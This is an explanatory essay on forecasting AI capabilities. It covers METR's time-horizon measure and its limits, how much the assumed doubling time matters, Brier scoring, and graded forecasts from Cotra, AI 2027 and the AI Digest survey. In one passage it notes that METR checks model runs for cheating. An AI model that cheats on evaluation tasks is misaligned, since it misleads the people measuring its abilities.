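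A forecast may need revising even if it contained no mistake. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called those numbers much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. That estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), so she added simpler evidence. Of the 19 software tasks in the test that take people more than eight hours, the model could solve 14 at least some of the time.

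Both of Cotra's forecasts belong in the record, because replacing old numbers with new ones would hide a forecaster's errors. The revision may turn out worse than the original. In its latest update, in late November, METR put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, which is the top of Cotra's January range and less than half of her March figure. It is too early to score either forecast, because METR has changed its tasks, Astra dates from September, and the year isn't over.

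### METR's time horizons

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the procedure is roughly this:

1. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For some tasks, METR has to rely on experts' estimates.
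2. It runs the model six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating.
3. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

   chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × log₂(horizon / task length)))

4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports the length at which it crosses 80%.

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.6, a model that completes two-hour tasks half the time completes 24-minute tasks four times out of five.

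A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. The people METR pays to do the tasks start without background knowledge, like a new hire, and need longer than someone who knows the project, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do whatever an employee does in two hours. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some models, so an analyst can't expect a figure on release day.

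By 2026 the test was becoming too easy for the models. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports results from a new set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main findings from other news outlets: the best models can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

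The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

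Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A program can check the results of all METR's original tasks, and models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. The November update included a task in which models designed new evaluations for METR to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. But Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", an improvement on a year earlier, when every model was clearly below it.

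Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the models' horizon on this real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam's estimates from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. He got them by converting scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index into horizons, which adds error. Real work also includes requests that nobody could fulfil, and if 15% of requests are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80%. Even so, the gap is far too large to treat a 40-hour horizon as the ability to replace a week of someone's work.

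### How much the assumed trend matters

Over a year, a horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d). METR's first estimate of the doubling time was seven months, and many forecasters now use about four. Starting from 40 hours, the choice has these effects:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year | Time to reach 2,000 hours (a working year) |
|---|---|---|---|
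| 3.6 months | 10 times | 403 hours | 20 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 320 hours | 23 months |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 131 hours | 40 months |

If the true starting point were 20 hours instead of 40, every date in the last column would be only one doubling time later, which is four months in the middle row. Changing the doubling time in that row from four months to seven would make the date 17 months later.

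The estimated doubling time depends on the period measured, so the data don't settle which trend to use. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer run. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, put growth at tenfold a year and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's 3.6-month doubling time also equals tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not come by November.

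Cotra's January forecast shows how the choice of trend can determine a forecast's range. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours. After a year, that would grow to 16 hours if it doubled every seven months, or 40 if it doubled every four. Her range of 15 to 40 hours therefore covered little more than the results of these two familiar trends. The AI Futures Project had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, until two of its forecasters changed theirs to 4 and 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

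### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a set of probability forecasts was from what happened. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 60% | No | 0.36 |
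| 30% | No | 0.09 |

The errors add up to 0.50, so the score is 0.125. Someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.25.

Overstating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score, on which lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 90% can expect 0.25.

Four forecasts are far too few to show skill. If the four probabilities in the table had been exactly right, the expected score would have been 0.175, with a standard deviation of 0.10 from luck alone. With 100 independent forecasts and the same mix of probabilities, the standard deviation would fall to 0.02.

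A score of 0.25 is also too easy to beat when most of the events are unlikely. If one in ten happens, always saying 10% scores 0.09 and requires no knowledge of the individual cases. A coin flip may be too hard a benchmark for the predictions that end each year's State of AI Report. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate may be a good result, because most of the predictions were of unusual events, but readers would need a probability for each prediction to work that out. The report's editors grade their own work, though they publish the reason for every verdict.

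### "AI 2027" against events

In February 2026, the authors of "AI 2027" graded their predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace:

| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
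| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The coding score rose by only 2.5 points, not the predicted 13. When they wrote the scenario, the authors also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research.

The 65% depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75%, but nearly half of the predictions concern computing power, so the authors averaged by category and accepted the lower grade. They also admitted an error in their original graph of time horizons. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph and 104% of the pace on a corrected version. The correction makes them look better, so it was important that they published both numbers.

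Nine months later, the same group found that it had been too cautious. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's inside assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. That forecast was badly wrong if the 1.7 is right, but METR's own range was wide. Revenue is firmer evidence that events have moved faster than the scenario, in which the leading company reached $55 billion a year in 2026. Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion in July.

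### The survey for 2025

A survey by the AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom came through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results:

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
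| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological change as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

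The forecasters predicted most benchmark scores well, underestimated revenue by almost half, and overestimated public concern. They predicted the published FrontierMath score correctly, but many problems in that version of the benchmark were broken, so they did not necessarily predict the models' ability.

The forecasters did worse on OpenAI's risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. All three rose, so the Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. Three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill, but the 30% reflects a real mistake, since many forecasters doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

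Revenue forecasts can also be too high. The scorecard *Situational Awareness* grades the 2024 essay series of the same name by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It found that the essays' benchmark predictions had come true by 2026, but that revenue was well behind the forecast of about $100 billion a year.

On 17 January, the AI Futures Project invited forecasts for 2026 on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Nobody can score them in full until the year ends.

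### Do full-time trackers forecast better?

Nobody has shown that well-known forecasters do better than other people. In the survey for 2025, Cotra came third and Peter Wildeford, another prominent forecaster, came 14th. Those rankings suggest that they might, but Epoch picked out these two names after seeing the results. If 20 well-known forecasters had taken part and were no better than anyone else, there would still have been about a one in seven chance of at least two reaching the top 14. People who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

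Full-time tracking probably helps most with knowing the current numbers. The survey's starting figure for revenue was $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part was four months old, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the right figure would have given $19.2 billion, still too low but closer. An analyst who had kept up with the news would have started from the right figure, but reading would not have revealed that revenue was about to grow almost fivefold.

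A fair comparison would use the same questions to score full-time analysts, people who follow AI casually, and a simple rule that extends last year's trend. It would need far more than a dozen questions, and the organisers would have to decide who counts as a full-time analyst before seeing any scores.
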